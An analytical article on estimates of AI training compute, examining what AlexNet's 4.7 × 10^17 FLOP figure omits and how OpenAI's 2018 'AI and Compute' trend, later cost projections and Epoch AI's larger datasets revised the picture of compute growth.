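Under Epoch AI's rules, AlexNet should qualify as "Confident". An estimate qualifies if it needs no assumptions, and the layer-by-layer count needs very few. Even an estimate from GPU time can qualify if the only unknown is a utilisation within the typical range. However, the label applies to the whole record and reflects the least certain of its training compute, parameter count and dataset size. The database's "Confidence" column gives the label Epoch AI actually assigned. DataHub, which republishes open datasets, includes that column in its March 2026 copy, along with columns for utilisation and estimation method.

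## Which training runs the figure leaves out

OpenAI's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP is the compute needed to train one network once. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained many more networks in 2011 and 2012, including the seven behind their winning entry, but the usual method counts only one of them. OpenAI writes in a note on its method that "we ignore ensemble models", meaning groups of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. Sevilla and colleagues record only the final training run of each system, explaining that researchers often train a system several times to choose its settings and that papers often don't report those runs.

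For AlexNet, the choice of which training runs to count affects the compute figure more than any error in estimating it. The winning entry probably took at least seven times as much compute as the single network, a difference well outside OpenAI's margin of error.

### What the winning entry contained

ImageNet (2012), the competition's official results page, lists two classification entries from the Toronto team, SuperVision. One used only the supplied training images and had a top-5 error of 16.4%. The other won with an error of 15.3% and also used images from ImageNet's Fall 2011 release, the full collection of about 15 million images in 22,000 categories.

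Krizhevsky and colleagues pre-trained some of their networks. They first trained these networks to classify the images in the full ImageNet collection, then continued the training ("fine-tuning") on the competition's 1,000 categories.

| System | Top-5 error in 2012 |
|---|---|
| One network, competition images only | 18.2% (validation images) |
| Five networks, competition images only | 16.4% (test images) |
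| One pre-trained network | 16.6% (validation images) |
| Seven networks: the five above and two pre-trained ones | 15.3% (test images) |
| Best entry from another team | 26.2% (test images) |

The winning entry therefore consisted of seven networks, two of them pre-trained on the full collection. Mixing validation and test results makes little difference here, since Krizhevsky and colleagues found that the two differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

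The file names on the results page don't quite match this description. The file for the five-network entry is labelled 131, 137, 145, 135 and 145f. The winning file has seven labels, which are the same ones without 135, plus 141, 146.2009 and 146.2011. If each label stands for one network, the team replaced 135 with 141 before adding the pre-trained pair. The endings 2009 and 2011 may refer to ImageNet releases, in which case one of the pair was trained on the smaller Fall 2009 release of 8.9 million images. This is a guess, because the results page doesn't explain the labels, and Krizhevsky and colleagues write that both networks used the 2011 release.

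The table also shows which error rate belongs with the compute figure. A single network trained with 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP had an error of 18.2% in the 2012 competition. The winning 15.3% came from seven networks combined, so quoting it beside the single-network figure understates the compute used to reach it. The 17.0% in the paper's abstract is from a single network, but on the test images of the 2010 competition.

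### What the seven networks would have cost

Training five networks with AlexNet's layers for 90 epochs each takes 5 × 4.69 × 10^17 = 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe the five only as "similar", so this assumes that they had the same layer sizes and length of training.

The compute for the pre-trained pair is much harder to estimate because Krizhevsky and colleagues don't report how many passes they made through the 15 million images. At AlexNet's 4.35 billion FLOP per training image, one pass takes 6.5 × 10^16 FLOP, 12.5 times as much as one pass through the competition's 1.2 million images. The table below uses 10 and 90 passes only as illustrations. Ten passes give each network 150 million images, somewhat more than the 108 million in an ordinary AlexNet run, and 90 is the number of passes in that ordinary run. The last column converts each total into days on one computer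 with two GTX 580s, at 5.5 days per ordinary run. Totals are sums of unrounded numbers.

| What is counted | Multiple of one run | FLOP | Days on one computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, trained once | 1 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 5.5 |
| Five networks | 5 | 2.3 × 10^18 | 28 |
| Pre-trained pair, 10 passes (illustration) | 2.8 | 1.3 × 10^18 | 15 |
| Pre-trained pair, 90 passes (illustration) | 25 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 138 |
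| All seven, 10 passes (illustration) | 7.8 | 3.7 × 10^18 | 43 |
| All seven, 90 passes (illustration) | 30 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 165 |

These totals are slightly low for the pre-trained pair. An output layer with 22,000 categories instead of 1,000 adds about 86 million multiply-adds per image, or 12%. Krizhevsky and colleagues also mention a sixth convolutional layer after the last pooling layer. They don't give its size, but a copy of the fifth layer would add only about 2% there, because it would work on a 6 × 6 grid. Fine-tuning also adds compute, but even 90 more passes through the competition images would add only as much as one ordinary run per network.

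The true number of passes was probably nearer 10 than 90. At 90, training the pair of networks would have taken a two-GPU computer four and a half months. The team could have fit this in by starting before the 2012 competition opened, since the Fall 2011 release was already out. But Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that combining many models appears "too expensive for big neural networks that already take several days to train", and they presented dropout as a substitute that needs less computation.

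All this extra training lowered the error by 2.9 percentage points, from 18.2% to 15.3%. A single network would still have beaten the best rival by 8 points. Pre-training may also have improved accuracy with less compute than averaging networks did. One pre-trained network came within 0.2 points of the five-network average and, ignoring fine-tuning, would have needed less compute if its pre-training took fewer than about 36 passes through its training data.

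Running the finished networks on the test images adds little to the totals. Each network averaged its predictions over ten patches per image, so running seven networks on the 150,000 test images that Krizhevsky and colleagues mention would take about 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP, or 3% of one training run.

### Trial runs and tuning by hand

The seven networks were only the ones the team kept. The paper contains plenty of evidence of others, though no count of them. Krizhevsky and colleagues report how the error changed when they:

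- halved the filters so that the network fitted on one GPU
- left out the rescaling of neighbouring channels
- used pooling windows that don't overlap
- left out the random shifts in image colour

They also write that the network overfits badly without dropout or without random patches, that a little weight decay (shrinking the weights slightly at every step) was important for learning, and that removing any one of the five convolutional layers made the results worse. One extra network for each of these changes would bring the total to twelve. If all twelve had AlexNet's compute per image and ran for the full 90 epochs, they would have taken 5.6 × 10^18 FLOP, more than the whole winning entry took under the 10-pass illustration. But several of these variants were smaller than AlexNet, and the team may have stopped some early.

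Choosing settings would have required more runs. The rescaling step has four constants, which the team picked by checking results on validation images. They also trained a network on half of the 8.9 million images in the Fall 2009 release of ImageNet. If it ran for 90 passes, that training would have used about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP. The abstract on the conference website gives a top-5 error of 18.9% on the 2010 test images, while the paper gives 17.0%, most likely because the abstract describes an earlier, weaker version of the network.

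Some of the hand tuning required no additional compute because it took place within the 90 epochs already counted. Krizhevsky and colleagues manually adjusted the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, during training. They divided it by ten whenever the validation error stopped improving, and did so three times before the run ended.

The best evidence on the scale of the trial runs comes from the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025). According to Hsu, Krizhevsky trained the network on a computer with two NVIDIA cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. Over the following year he "constantly tweaked the network's parameters and retrained it" until it beat its competitors.

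We can use that account to estimate a rough upper limit on the year's compute. Two GTX 580s running all year at the speed of the final run would have completed about 66 runs of 5.5 days, or 3.1 × 10^19 FLOP. At their rated peak speed, they could have performed at most 1.0 × 10^20 FLOP. The machine was surely idle at times, so the real total was probably lower, unless the team also used other computers.

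The labels on the competition files suggest that the team used other computers or that many runs were short. If the 146 in these labels were a running count of full-length runs, those runs would have taken 803 days on one machine. The numbers could just as well refer to configurations, including ones Krizhevsky abandoned after a few hours.

Training on the 2012 images has a tighter limit, because the organisers released them on 16 June and closed submissions on 30 September (ImageNet, 2012). One two-GPU computer could have finished 19 ordinary runs in those 106 days, and the five networks in the smaller entry would have used five of those runs. Krizhevsky and colleagues did most of their experiments on the 2010 images because only that year's competition had published its test labels.

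### Whether the original code settles the run length

In March 2025 the museum and Google, which had bought the team's company, published AlexNet's original source code. Many versions existed, so Google's staff helped the museum identify the one from 2012. Hsu warns that other code called AlexNet is often reconstructed from the paper.

An authentic copy of the source code is useful for checking layer sizes, but neither Hsu's article nor the Computer History Museum's press release, *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025), gives the number of epochs, pre-training passes or discarded runs. The code can define the network and how it learns, but counting the training runs requires logs, and the code may not record when Krizhevsky changed the learning rate by hand.

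Even the length of the final run is uncertain. The paper gives five to six days, but the Krizhevsky and colleagues slides for the October 2012 workshop and the team's summary for the competition give "about a week". Seven days at OpenAI's assumed utilisation of 0.33 would come to 6.3 × 10^17 FLOP, about a third more than the layer-by-layer count. The difference between the reported durations may be only loose rounding, and it affects only the estimate from GPU time.

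### Why estimators count one run anyway

Counting only the final run is practical because analysts can apply the same rule to nearly every model. Papers usually give enough detail to estimate the compute for that run, but seldom enough to estimate it for the others. If a dataset included trial runs, it would mix real counts for a few well-documented projects with guesses for the rest, and differences between models would partly reflect how much detail each paper gave.

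The rule also leaves the growth rate unchanged if the uncounted compute is a constant multiple of the counted compute. If every team used ten times as much compute on trial runs as on its final run, including the trial runs would move every point on the chart up by the same distance, and the slope of the fitted line would stay the same. Correcting only AlexNet would make later growth look slower, because AlexNet is the first point.

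OpenAI also left out ensembles because it wanted to measure how much compute researchers could usefully put into one model, which depended on how well they could spread the training over many chips. Ensembles are easy to spread, because their members train independently. Seven networks on seven computers finish as quickly as one network on one computer, so a chart that counted ensembles would mostly show how many computers a team owned.

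The rule understates the compute needed to produce a result. A laboratory that wanted to repeat the 2012 victory without knowing in advance which settings work would need far more than 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. There is also little reason to expect the ratio of a project's total compute to its final run's compute to be constant. Krizhevsky could make dozens of attempts because each one took less than a week on a home computer. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the largest training runs used hardware costing millions of dollars, and few teams could repeat a run of that size dozens of times. If the ratio has shrunk as runs have grown, total project compute has risen more slowly than final-run compute. There doesn't seem to be enough published data to test this.

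OpenAI also applied the rule unevenly. Its figure for Neural Architecture Search includes all 12,800 networks that the search program trained. Training one of them took about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP, a third of AlexNet's total, but the whole search took about 4,000 times AlexNet's total. Including every network is defensible because the program learned from each one's score which designs to try next. The 12,800 runs were therefore its training, much as AlphaGo Zero's games against itself were part of its own. But Krizhevsky also spent a year training networks and using their scores to decide what to try next, and OpenAI's figure for AlexNet leaves those runs out.

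## How the 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" built a trend from AlexNet

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and compute* on OpenAI's blog on 16 May 2018. They estimated the compute used in one training run for each of 15 AI systems and fitted a log-linear trend to the estimates. Compute doubled every 3.4 months along the fitted line, and the largest run on the chart used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. These two numbers come from different calculations, though readers often treat them as one finding.

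### The 15 systems

To be included, a result had to be fairly famous, its training had to be compute-heavy by the standards of the day, and the published details had to be sufficient for an estimate. In most cases, Amodei and Hernandez confirmed the estimate with the original researchers. The table uses the operation count where OpenAI published one and the estimate from GPU time otherwise. The last column divides each value by AlexNet's.

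| System | Year | Task | Petaflop/s-days | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | images | 0.0054 | 1 |
| Dropout | 2012 | images | 0.0021 | 0.4 |
| Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets | 2013 | images | 0.0062 | 1.1 |
| DQN | 2013 | Atari games | 0.000027 | 0.005 |
| Seq2Seq | 2014 | translation | 0.085 | 16 |
| GoogleNet | 2014 | images | on the chart only | |
| VGG | 2014 | images | 0.098 | 18 |
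| DeepSpeech2 | 2015 | speech | 0.30 | 56 |
| ResNets | 2015 | images | 0.117 | 22 |
| Neural Machine Translation | 2016 | translation | 79 | 15,000 |
| Xception | 2016 | images | 5.0 | 930 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 2016 | network design | 22 | 4,100 |
| TI7 Dota 1v1 | 2017 | video game | on the chart only | |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Go | on the chart only | |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | Go, chess, shogi | on the chart only | |

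OpenAI worked out 11 of the 15 values in an appendix. The other four appear only as points on the chart, including AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program at the top of the 300,000-fold rise. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. That is about 344,000 times AlexNet's value, which is consistent with "more than 300,000".

OpenAI didn't apply its selection criteria consistently. The sample includes DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, although it hardly "used a lot of compute" for its time: it came a year after AlexNet and took about 1/200 of the compute. OpenAI doesn't explain why it included DQN, but the most likely reason is DQN's fame. OpenAI listed other important results that used modest compute separately and left them out of the fit. That list includes *Attention is all you need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer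 (the network design behind today's language models), at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 3,300 times DQN's compute. Including DQN also makes the fitted line steeper, because its value is low and near the start of the period.

The requirement for published information probably has the opposite effect. Companies often keep the details of commercial systems secret, and OpenAI suspected that runs on AlphaGo Zero's scale "may already be happening in a production context". If so, the chart misses some of the largest runs from the last years it covers.

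Some of the remaining points are also rough. Four of the 11 published values (Dropout, Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets, Xception and Neural Machine Translation) are based on GPU time alone. The translation value also depends on a guess about the production version's compute. OpenAI started from a nine-day run on 96 GPUs, or about 2.5 petaflop/s-days. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but made one pass through it instead of ten, so it needed 10 to 100 times the compute. OpenAI multiplied by √(10 × 100), or about 32, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The true value could therefore be anywhere from 25 to 250 petaflop/s-days, even if the rest of the estimate is right.

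#### Where the extra compute came from

OpenAI attributed the growth partly to better chips, but mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Its figures for Neural Architecture Search support this. AlexNet used two GPUs for 5.5 days, and the search used 800 GPUs for 28 days. The search had 400 times as many GPUs, ran about five times as long and used chips that were 2.7 times as fast. Together these factors increased compute about 5,400 times, with faster chips contributing very little.

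OpenAI also divided the chart into periods according to the hardware that researchers could use:

- Before 2012, few researchers trained networks on GPUs at all.
- From 2012 to 2014, most runs used one to eight GPUs, for totals of 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days. AlexNet belongs here.
- From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs and reached 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. Spreading the training data over still more chips brought diminishing returns.
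- In 2016 and 2017, much larger batches, architecture search and Google's custom chips (TPUs) raised that ceiling, at least for some applications.

### The fitted line and the 300,000-fold ratio

The headline ratio needs only two systems. A 300,000-fold rise is log2(300,000) = 18.2 doublings. About 60 months passed between AlexNet's win in October 2012 and the publication of AlphaGo Zero in October 2017:

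60 months / 18.2 doublings = 3.3 months per doubling

The 3.4-month doubling time comes from a line fitted to all 15 systems, which rises by about 1.05 orders of magnitude a year. Over 60 months the line rises about 205,000-fold, somewhat less than the increase in compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI gives no margin of error for the slope.

The fitted line implies that compute grew by a factor of 11.5 a year, and the ratio implies a factor of 12.5. OpenAI describes the trend as "roughly a factor of 10 each year". These differences don't matter for most purposes. However, the ratio ignores the 13 systems other than AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, so it matches the slope only if those two lie about equally far above or below the fitted line.

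The ratio also applies only to particular systems and dates, which some accounts soon ignored. Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018), a news report published the day after the post, applied the 300,000-fold figure to AlphaZero, a different program from AlphaGo Zero. In May 2020, the introduction to 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* applied it to "the best AI systems today", although the measurement stopped in 2017.

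### The correction

AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves the post's original wording from May 2018, which gave compute a doubling time of 3.5 months, compared with 18 months for Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval). At the 18-month rate, compute would have grown only 12-fold since 2012. OpenAI later changed the doubling time for compute to 3.4 months and the Moore's law period to two years, which reduced the 12-fold figure to 7-fold.

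The fit itself probably didn't change. The original chart caption, which AI Impacts copied, gives the doubling time as 3.43 months, so the first version of the text seems to have wrongly rounded it to 3.5 instead of 3.4. Carey's July 2018 calculations still use 3.5 months. Over five years, a doubling time of 3.5 months gives about 145,000-fold growth, compared with about 205,000-fold for 3.4 months.

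Correcting the doubling time of Moore's law from 18 months to two years matters more for OpenAI's comparison with AI compute. The 300,000-fold increase in compute is 25,000 times the original 12-fold figure for Moore's law and about 43,000 times the corrected 7-fold figure. Both Moore's law figures also seem to cover a longer period than the 60 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Twelvefold growth takes 64 months at 18 months per doubling, and sevenfold growth takes 67 months at two years per doubling, so OpenAI may have counted up to the post's publication in May 2018. Over 60 months, Moore's law gives 10-fold growth at the old rate and 5.7-fold at the corrected one.

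### The 2019 addendum

In November 2019 OpenAI published an addendum that extended the chart back to 1959. Sevilla and colleagues credit it to Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever had also co-written the AlexNet paper. Sevilla and colleagues count ten added papers, though the chart seems to have eleven labels before AlexNet. The labels begin with the perceptron, an early single-layer neural network, and include NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, the backgammon program TD-Gammon, and LeNet-5, a convolutional network for reading handwritten characters.

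The older systems follow a doubling time of about two years, close to Moore's law. OpenAI's chart shows two eras with a bend around 2012, and AlexNet is the first system labeled in the modern era. At the old rate, a 300,000-fold rise would have taken 36 years instead of five. AlexNet was the earliest large run on the original post's chart of recent systems, and in the addendum it also marks the point where the growth rate changed.

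OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude in the older estimates, because computer designs varied and many papers left out hardware details. Where possible, it rebuilt the old models in software and counted their operations. This uncertainty has little effect on the two-year doubling time because the period is so long. Doubling every two years from 1959 to 2012 makes 26.5 doublings. If the growth over the period were wrong by a factor of ten, the number of doublings would change by 3.3, and the doubling time would be 21 or 27 months instead of 24, still far longer than the 3.4 months found for the period after 2012.

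OpenAI also found that, in the older data, funding booms and "AI winters" had only a small effect on training compute. It excluded expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which attracted much of the investment in that era but involve no training run. It suspected that growth was slower before 2012 because of the limits of available computers and how much people were willing to spend on experiments, but warned against drawing a strong conclusion from this data alone.

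### How long the trend could last

In 2018, OpenAI was cautious about whether the trend would continue. It wrote that cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a run, that physics would limit the chips' efficiency, and that past trends can't show how long a trend will continue. Its positive claim was only that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term".

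"AI and Compute" concluded that "absolute limits remain far away" because the largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. This was less reassuring than it sounded, because the trend would reach that limit in about five years. Going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes 17.6 doublings, each lasting 3.4 months if hardware prices stay constant. AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero were also about five years apart.

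#### Carey's calculation

Two months after the post, Carey calculated on the AI Impacts blog when the trend would become unaffordable. This required a starting cost, a growth rate for cost and a limit on spending.

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. DeepMind's chief executive had mentioned hardware worth up to $35 million, but other projects also used it. Renting Google's chips at public prices would also have cost about $35 million, but Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was a tenth of that.

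He combined a tenfold rise in compute every 0.97 years with a tenfold fall in the price of computation every 4 to 12 years, and estimated that the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He set the spending ceiling at $20 billion for companies, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and at $200 billion for the US government, or 1% of GDP, about the share spent on the Manhattan Project.

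| Who pays | Ceiling | Carey's result | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large technology company | $20 billion | 3.5 to 4.5 years | 3.5 to 4.2 years |
| The US government | $200 billion | 5 to 6 years | 4.5 to 5.5 years |

The last column corrects an error in Carey's footnotes. Compute takes 0.97 years to rise tenfold, but his formula uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold rises per year, which should be 1.03. With the correct value, cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. The error made the trend look affordable for up to half a year too long, which hardly affects his conclusion. Specialised chips that made computation another 1,000 times cheaper would keep the trend affordable for three to four more years, which is how Carey reached his outer limit of ten years.

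Carey contrasted this with a statement by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had told a US House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to last five more years on existing types of hardware. Carey called this "a bold prediction" because he thought companies would drop out before then.

Carey also asked what milestones the trend would reach before it stopped. On a median estimate, simulating a human brain for the 18 years of a childhood would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach in about three and a half years. But published estimates for the same 18 years range from 200 to 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days, so this milestone isn't a reliable guide. He also used the gap between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero as a simpler way to gauge the distance to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities). Anyone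 who thinks AGI is further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet should expect it to be more than six years away.

#### Lohn and Musser's projection

Lohn and Musser (2022) made a similar projection in *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They estimated that a petaflop/s-day cost about $450 on chips rented from Google, assuming the chips ran at full speed. They then extended the 3.4-month doubling trend, assuming this price stayed constant.

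| Date | Projected cost of the largest run | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | about $450 billion | a year of the Apollo programme, as a share of GDP |
| June 2026 | over US GDP | |

Cheaper compute would only slightly delay the date when the cost passes US GDP. That date would move from June to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Each halving of the price offsets only one doubling of compute, and on this trend compute doubles every 3.4 months.

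Chip supply would limit the trend even sooner. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year. By December 2025, a single model on the trend line would need all of these chips for three years. Ten times as many chips would delay this by only a year. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might already have done so.

The brief's evidence for a break was that recent models fell below the trend line. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, against the 20,000 predicted by the line. This is hard to reconcile with another sentence in the brief, which describes the 3.4-month doubling as continuing "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 674,000 times AlexNet's compute, which is 19.4 doublings in 91 months, or one every 4.7 months.

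The 20,000 figure also helps place AlexNet relative to the trend line. Extended back from that figure at 3.4 months per doubling, the line gives about 36 petaflop/s-days for October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero used 1,860, and about 0.00018 for October 2012, when AlexNet used 0.0054. Both systems lie above the line, AlphaGo Zero by a factor of about 50 and AlexNet by about 30. Because these factors are similar, the ratio between the two systems gives nearly the same doubling time as the fit. The line's height also affects the forecast, since a line with the same slope drawn through AlphaGo Zero would have reached US GDP about 19 months earlier, in late 2024.

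June 2026 has passed, and no one has spent a year of US output on a training run. Compute has recently grown more slowly, by a factor of four to five a year according to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*. Spending has grown more slowly too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the cost of the leading machines doubles roughly every year, while Carey's inputs, with the error corrected, imply six- to ninefold annual growth in the cost of the largest run. One measure covers a whole machine and the other a single project, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Hernandez later said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that spending had more recently grown perhaps two- to fourfold a year, instead of tenfold.

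Carey, like Lohn and Musser, was therefore right that compute couldn't keep doubling every 3.4 months. Their arithmetic showed the longest that rate could last, but not how fast compute would grow afterward. The trend did "slow rather than end abruptly", as Lohn and Musser expected.

### Whether faster compute growth means faster progress

OpenAI presented the trend as a reason to prepare for systems "far outside today's capabilities", and many readers took it that way. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from the following year, recounts that its author at first saw the trend as evidence that powerful AI was closer than people thought.

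In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post revised in February 2019, Garfinkel argued that the same data can support the opposite conclusion. People had already seen how much AI improved between 2012 and 2018. If compute grew faster in those years than they had believed, each unit of growth produced less improvement than they had believed. And if compute was growing at a rate that nobody could afford for long, the improvement would soon slow.

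Figures from OpenAI's comparison show the size of the effect. Suppose someone in early 2018 credited all recent progress to compute and assumed that compute had followed Moore's law, growing 12-fold, or 3.6 doublings, since 2012. On learning that compute had doubled 18.2 times, this person should conclude that each doubling had delivered about a fifth of the progress they had thought. With the corrected Moore's law figure of 7-fold growth, the share would be less than a sixth.

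Garfinkel pointed out that in other fields, people usually see rapidly rising inputs as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that their research spending has grown exponentially while the pace of new drugs has stayed about the same. He argued that those who want to treat AI differently should explain why.

He also said that such an explanation would need to estimate, from other evidence, the compute required to match the human brain, show that the trend would reach that amount before funding ran out, and argue that having the compute would be nearly enough to build the system. The OpenAI data would then bring the expected date forward, perhaps from ten years away to five. Carey's brain milestones provide material for the first two steps, but Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three convincing at once.

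His argument works best against people who had a definite and mistaken belief about compute growth before May 2018. Someone without such a belief has nothing to revise downwards, and learns only that a lot of compute went into the progress they saw. The argument also has little bearing on thresholds, because low returns below a certain amount of compute don't rule out any abilities that appear only above it.

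Garfinkel added that the data cover only the best-funded projects. They are a good guide to the future if progress depends on what the richest team can do, but a much weaker one if it depends on the compute that a typical good researcher can get. OpenAI's list of results that used modest compute gives the second view some support. The transformer took about 16 times AlexNet's compute, while AlphaGo Zero, from the same year, took more than 300,000 times AlexNet's.

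## How larger datasets revised the trend after 2018

OpenAI's chart ended with the game-playing programs of late 2017. In April 2021, Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and argued that growth had stalled after OpenAI published its post, as Sevilla and colleagues recount. Lyzhov noted that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, took only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. That is about 0.6 doublings in the 31 months between the two systems, compared with the nine expected on OpenAI's trend. Carey's estimate for AlphaGo Zero would make the factor nearly 2, which is still less than one doubling.

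Lohn and Musser estimate that the trend line had reached 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 was released. Eleven more months of growth would have taken it to nearly 190,000 by April 2021. Staying on the line would have required a training run 50 to 100 times the size of GPT-3's, depending on how the line is read from OpenAI's chart. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3. At the same price per operation, the larger run would have cost $230 million to $460 million.

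Two systems are weak evidence that growth had stalled, so testing this required data on more systems. AlphaGo Zero was also so far above OpenAI's fitted line that growth measured from it was likely to look slow.

### The 2022 study

Sevilla and colleagues assembled 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022, about eight times as many as OpenAI had used. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one of four criteria: more than 1,000 citations, historical significance, an especially important advance, or use in a notable setting. Papers from 2020 onwards had little time to gather citations, so the researchers used their judgment to choose among them.

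They then removed systems that used unusually little compute. They compared the logarithm of each system's compute with the average for systems published within a year and a half of it, and dropped the system if it was more than two standard deviations below that average. This removed five systems, often from areas new to machine learning such as poker and the card game Hanabi, although the paper gives the number as seven in a figure caption.

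The researchers kept systems with unusually high compute, because those interested them most, and put the largest ones since late 2015 in a separate "large-scale" group. A system belonged in this group if its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for its time. They chose this threshold to reproduce a selection they had already made by eye, so it has no independent justification.

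They fitted a log-linear trend to each group and took 95% intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples:

| Period and group | Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all systems | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.5-fold |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 | 4.3-fold |
| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.3-fold |

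A more detailed table in the paper gives a narrower interval for the middle row, 5.1 to 6.2 months, based on 77 regular-scale systems from 2010 onwards. OpenAI's 3.4 months is outside both intervals.

#### One trend or two

The first large-scale system was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program from late 2015. The large-scale group starts two to three orders of magnitude above the regular-scale trend. Training compute doubled every 5.3 months for all systems up to 2016, and the regular-scale trend continued at nearly that pace afterward, with a doubling time of 5.9 months.

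Sevilla and colleagues think this jump explains why earlier analyses disagreed so much. OpenAI's line starts with ordinary systems such as AlexNet and ends with large-scale ones such as AlphaGo Zero, so its slope includes the jump between the groups as well as the growth within them. Lyzhov compared one large-scale system with another, which leaves out the jump. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted a single line to their own data for OpenAI's period, they also got a short doubling time, 3.7 months.

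Their data also fit a simpler account with a single trend, in which compute doubled about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months afterwards. They preferred two groups because the two-group account better predicted what happened after 2017, and because spending had jumped. They cited rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $12 million for AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II.

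The case for two groups is still fairly weak. The researchers list 13 systems that could reasonably go in either group, which is a lot when the large-scale group has only 16 members. They say they are not confident in the distinction, although lower thresholds changed their doubling times only slightly.

They also offer several possible reasons why large-scale compute grew more slowly than the rest:

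- The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 made GPUs scarce, and in Germany and Austria some sold for up to three times their list price.
- Splitting a very large model across many chips takes dedicated engineering teams, which laboratories needed time to build.
- Budgets may have been close to their limits. OpenAI, for example, had received $500 million in cloud credits from Microsoft, which would have had to cover its experiments as well as its largest run.
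- Companies may have trained larger models without publishing them.

The last of these would mean that the slowdown was partly an illusion, and the published data can't rule it out.

Growth also differed somewhat between fields. Between 2009 and 2022, compute doubled every 6.0 months for vision, AlexNet's field, and every 4.8 months for language. The estimate for games was 4.5 months, but it is very unreliable. It is based on only 13 systems, and its bootstrap interval runs from −4.1 to 35.5 months. The negative values mean that compute fell in some of the bootstrap samples.

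### The 2024 update

The dataset from the 2022 study grew into Epoch AI's public database. In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for notable models published since 2010, up from 98.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 3.7 to 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 4.9 to 5.7 | 5.0 |
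| Frontier, recent | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2-fold | 3.6 to 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5-fold | 7.4 to 12.2 | 3.7 |
| Largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0-fold | 3.1 to 7.3 | 5.2 |

Tripling the sample hardly changed the overall rate, which the 2022 data had put at 4.4-fold a year for 2010 to 2022. Models published after February 2022 also gave 4.4-fold growth a year, but the interval, from 1.5 to 11.8, was too wide to show whether growth had changed. It included OpenAI's figure of 11.5.

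#### The slowdown around 2018

A single straight line fits frontier models poorly. Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend and found that the best date for the bend was January 2018, with a plausible range from October 2016 to August 2019. Growth was slower after the bend. The bent line fit better than the straight one in all the resampled datasets, even after a penalty for its extra flexibility. For notable models as a whole, a bent line fit better in only 42% of resampled datasets, so the evidence for a change of pace is strong only at the frontier. The frontier fit leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, whose high compute would distort it.

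Epoch AI suggests that AI had a "compute overhang" between 2010 and 2018, meaning that experiments used far less hardware than was available. Researchers could scale up quickly by using more of the GPUs that already existed. Runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build. AlexNet, trained on two consumer graphics cards, fits the first part of this account well, though Epoch AI isn't confident the account is right.

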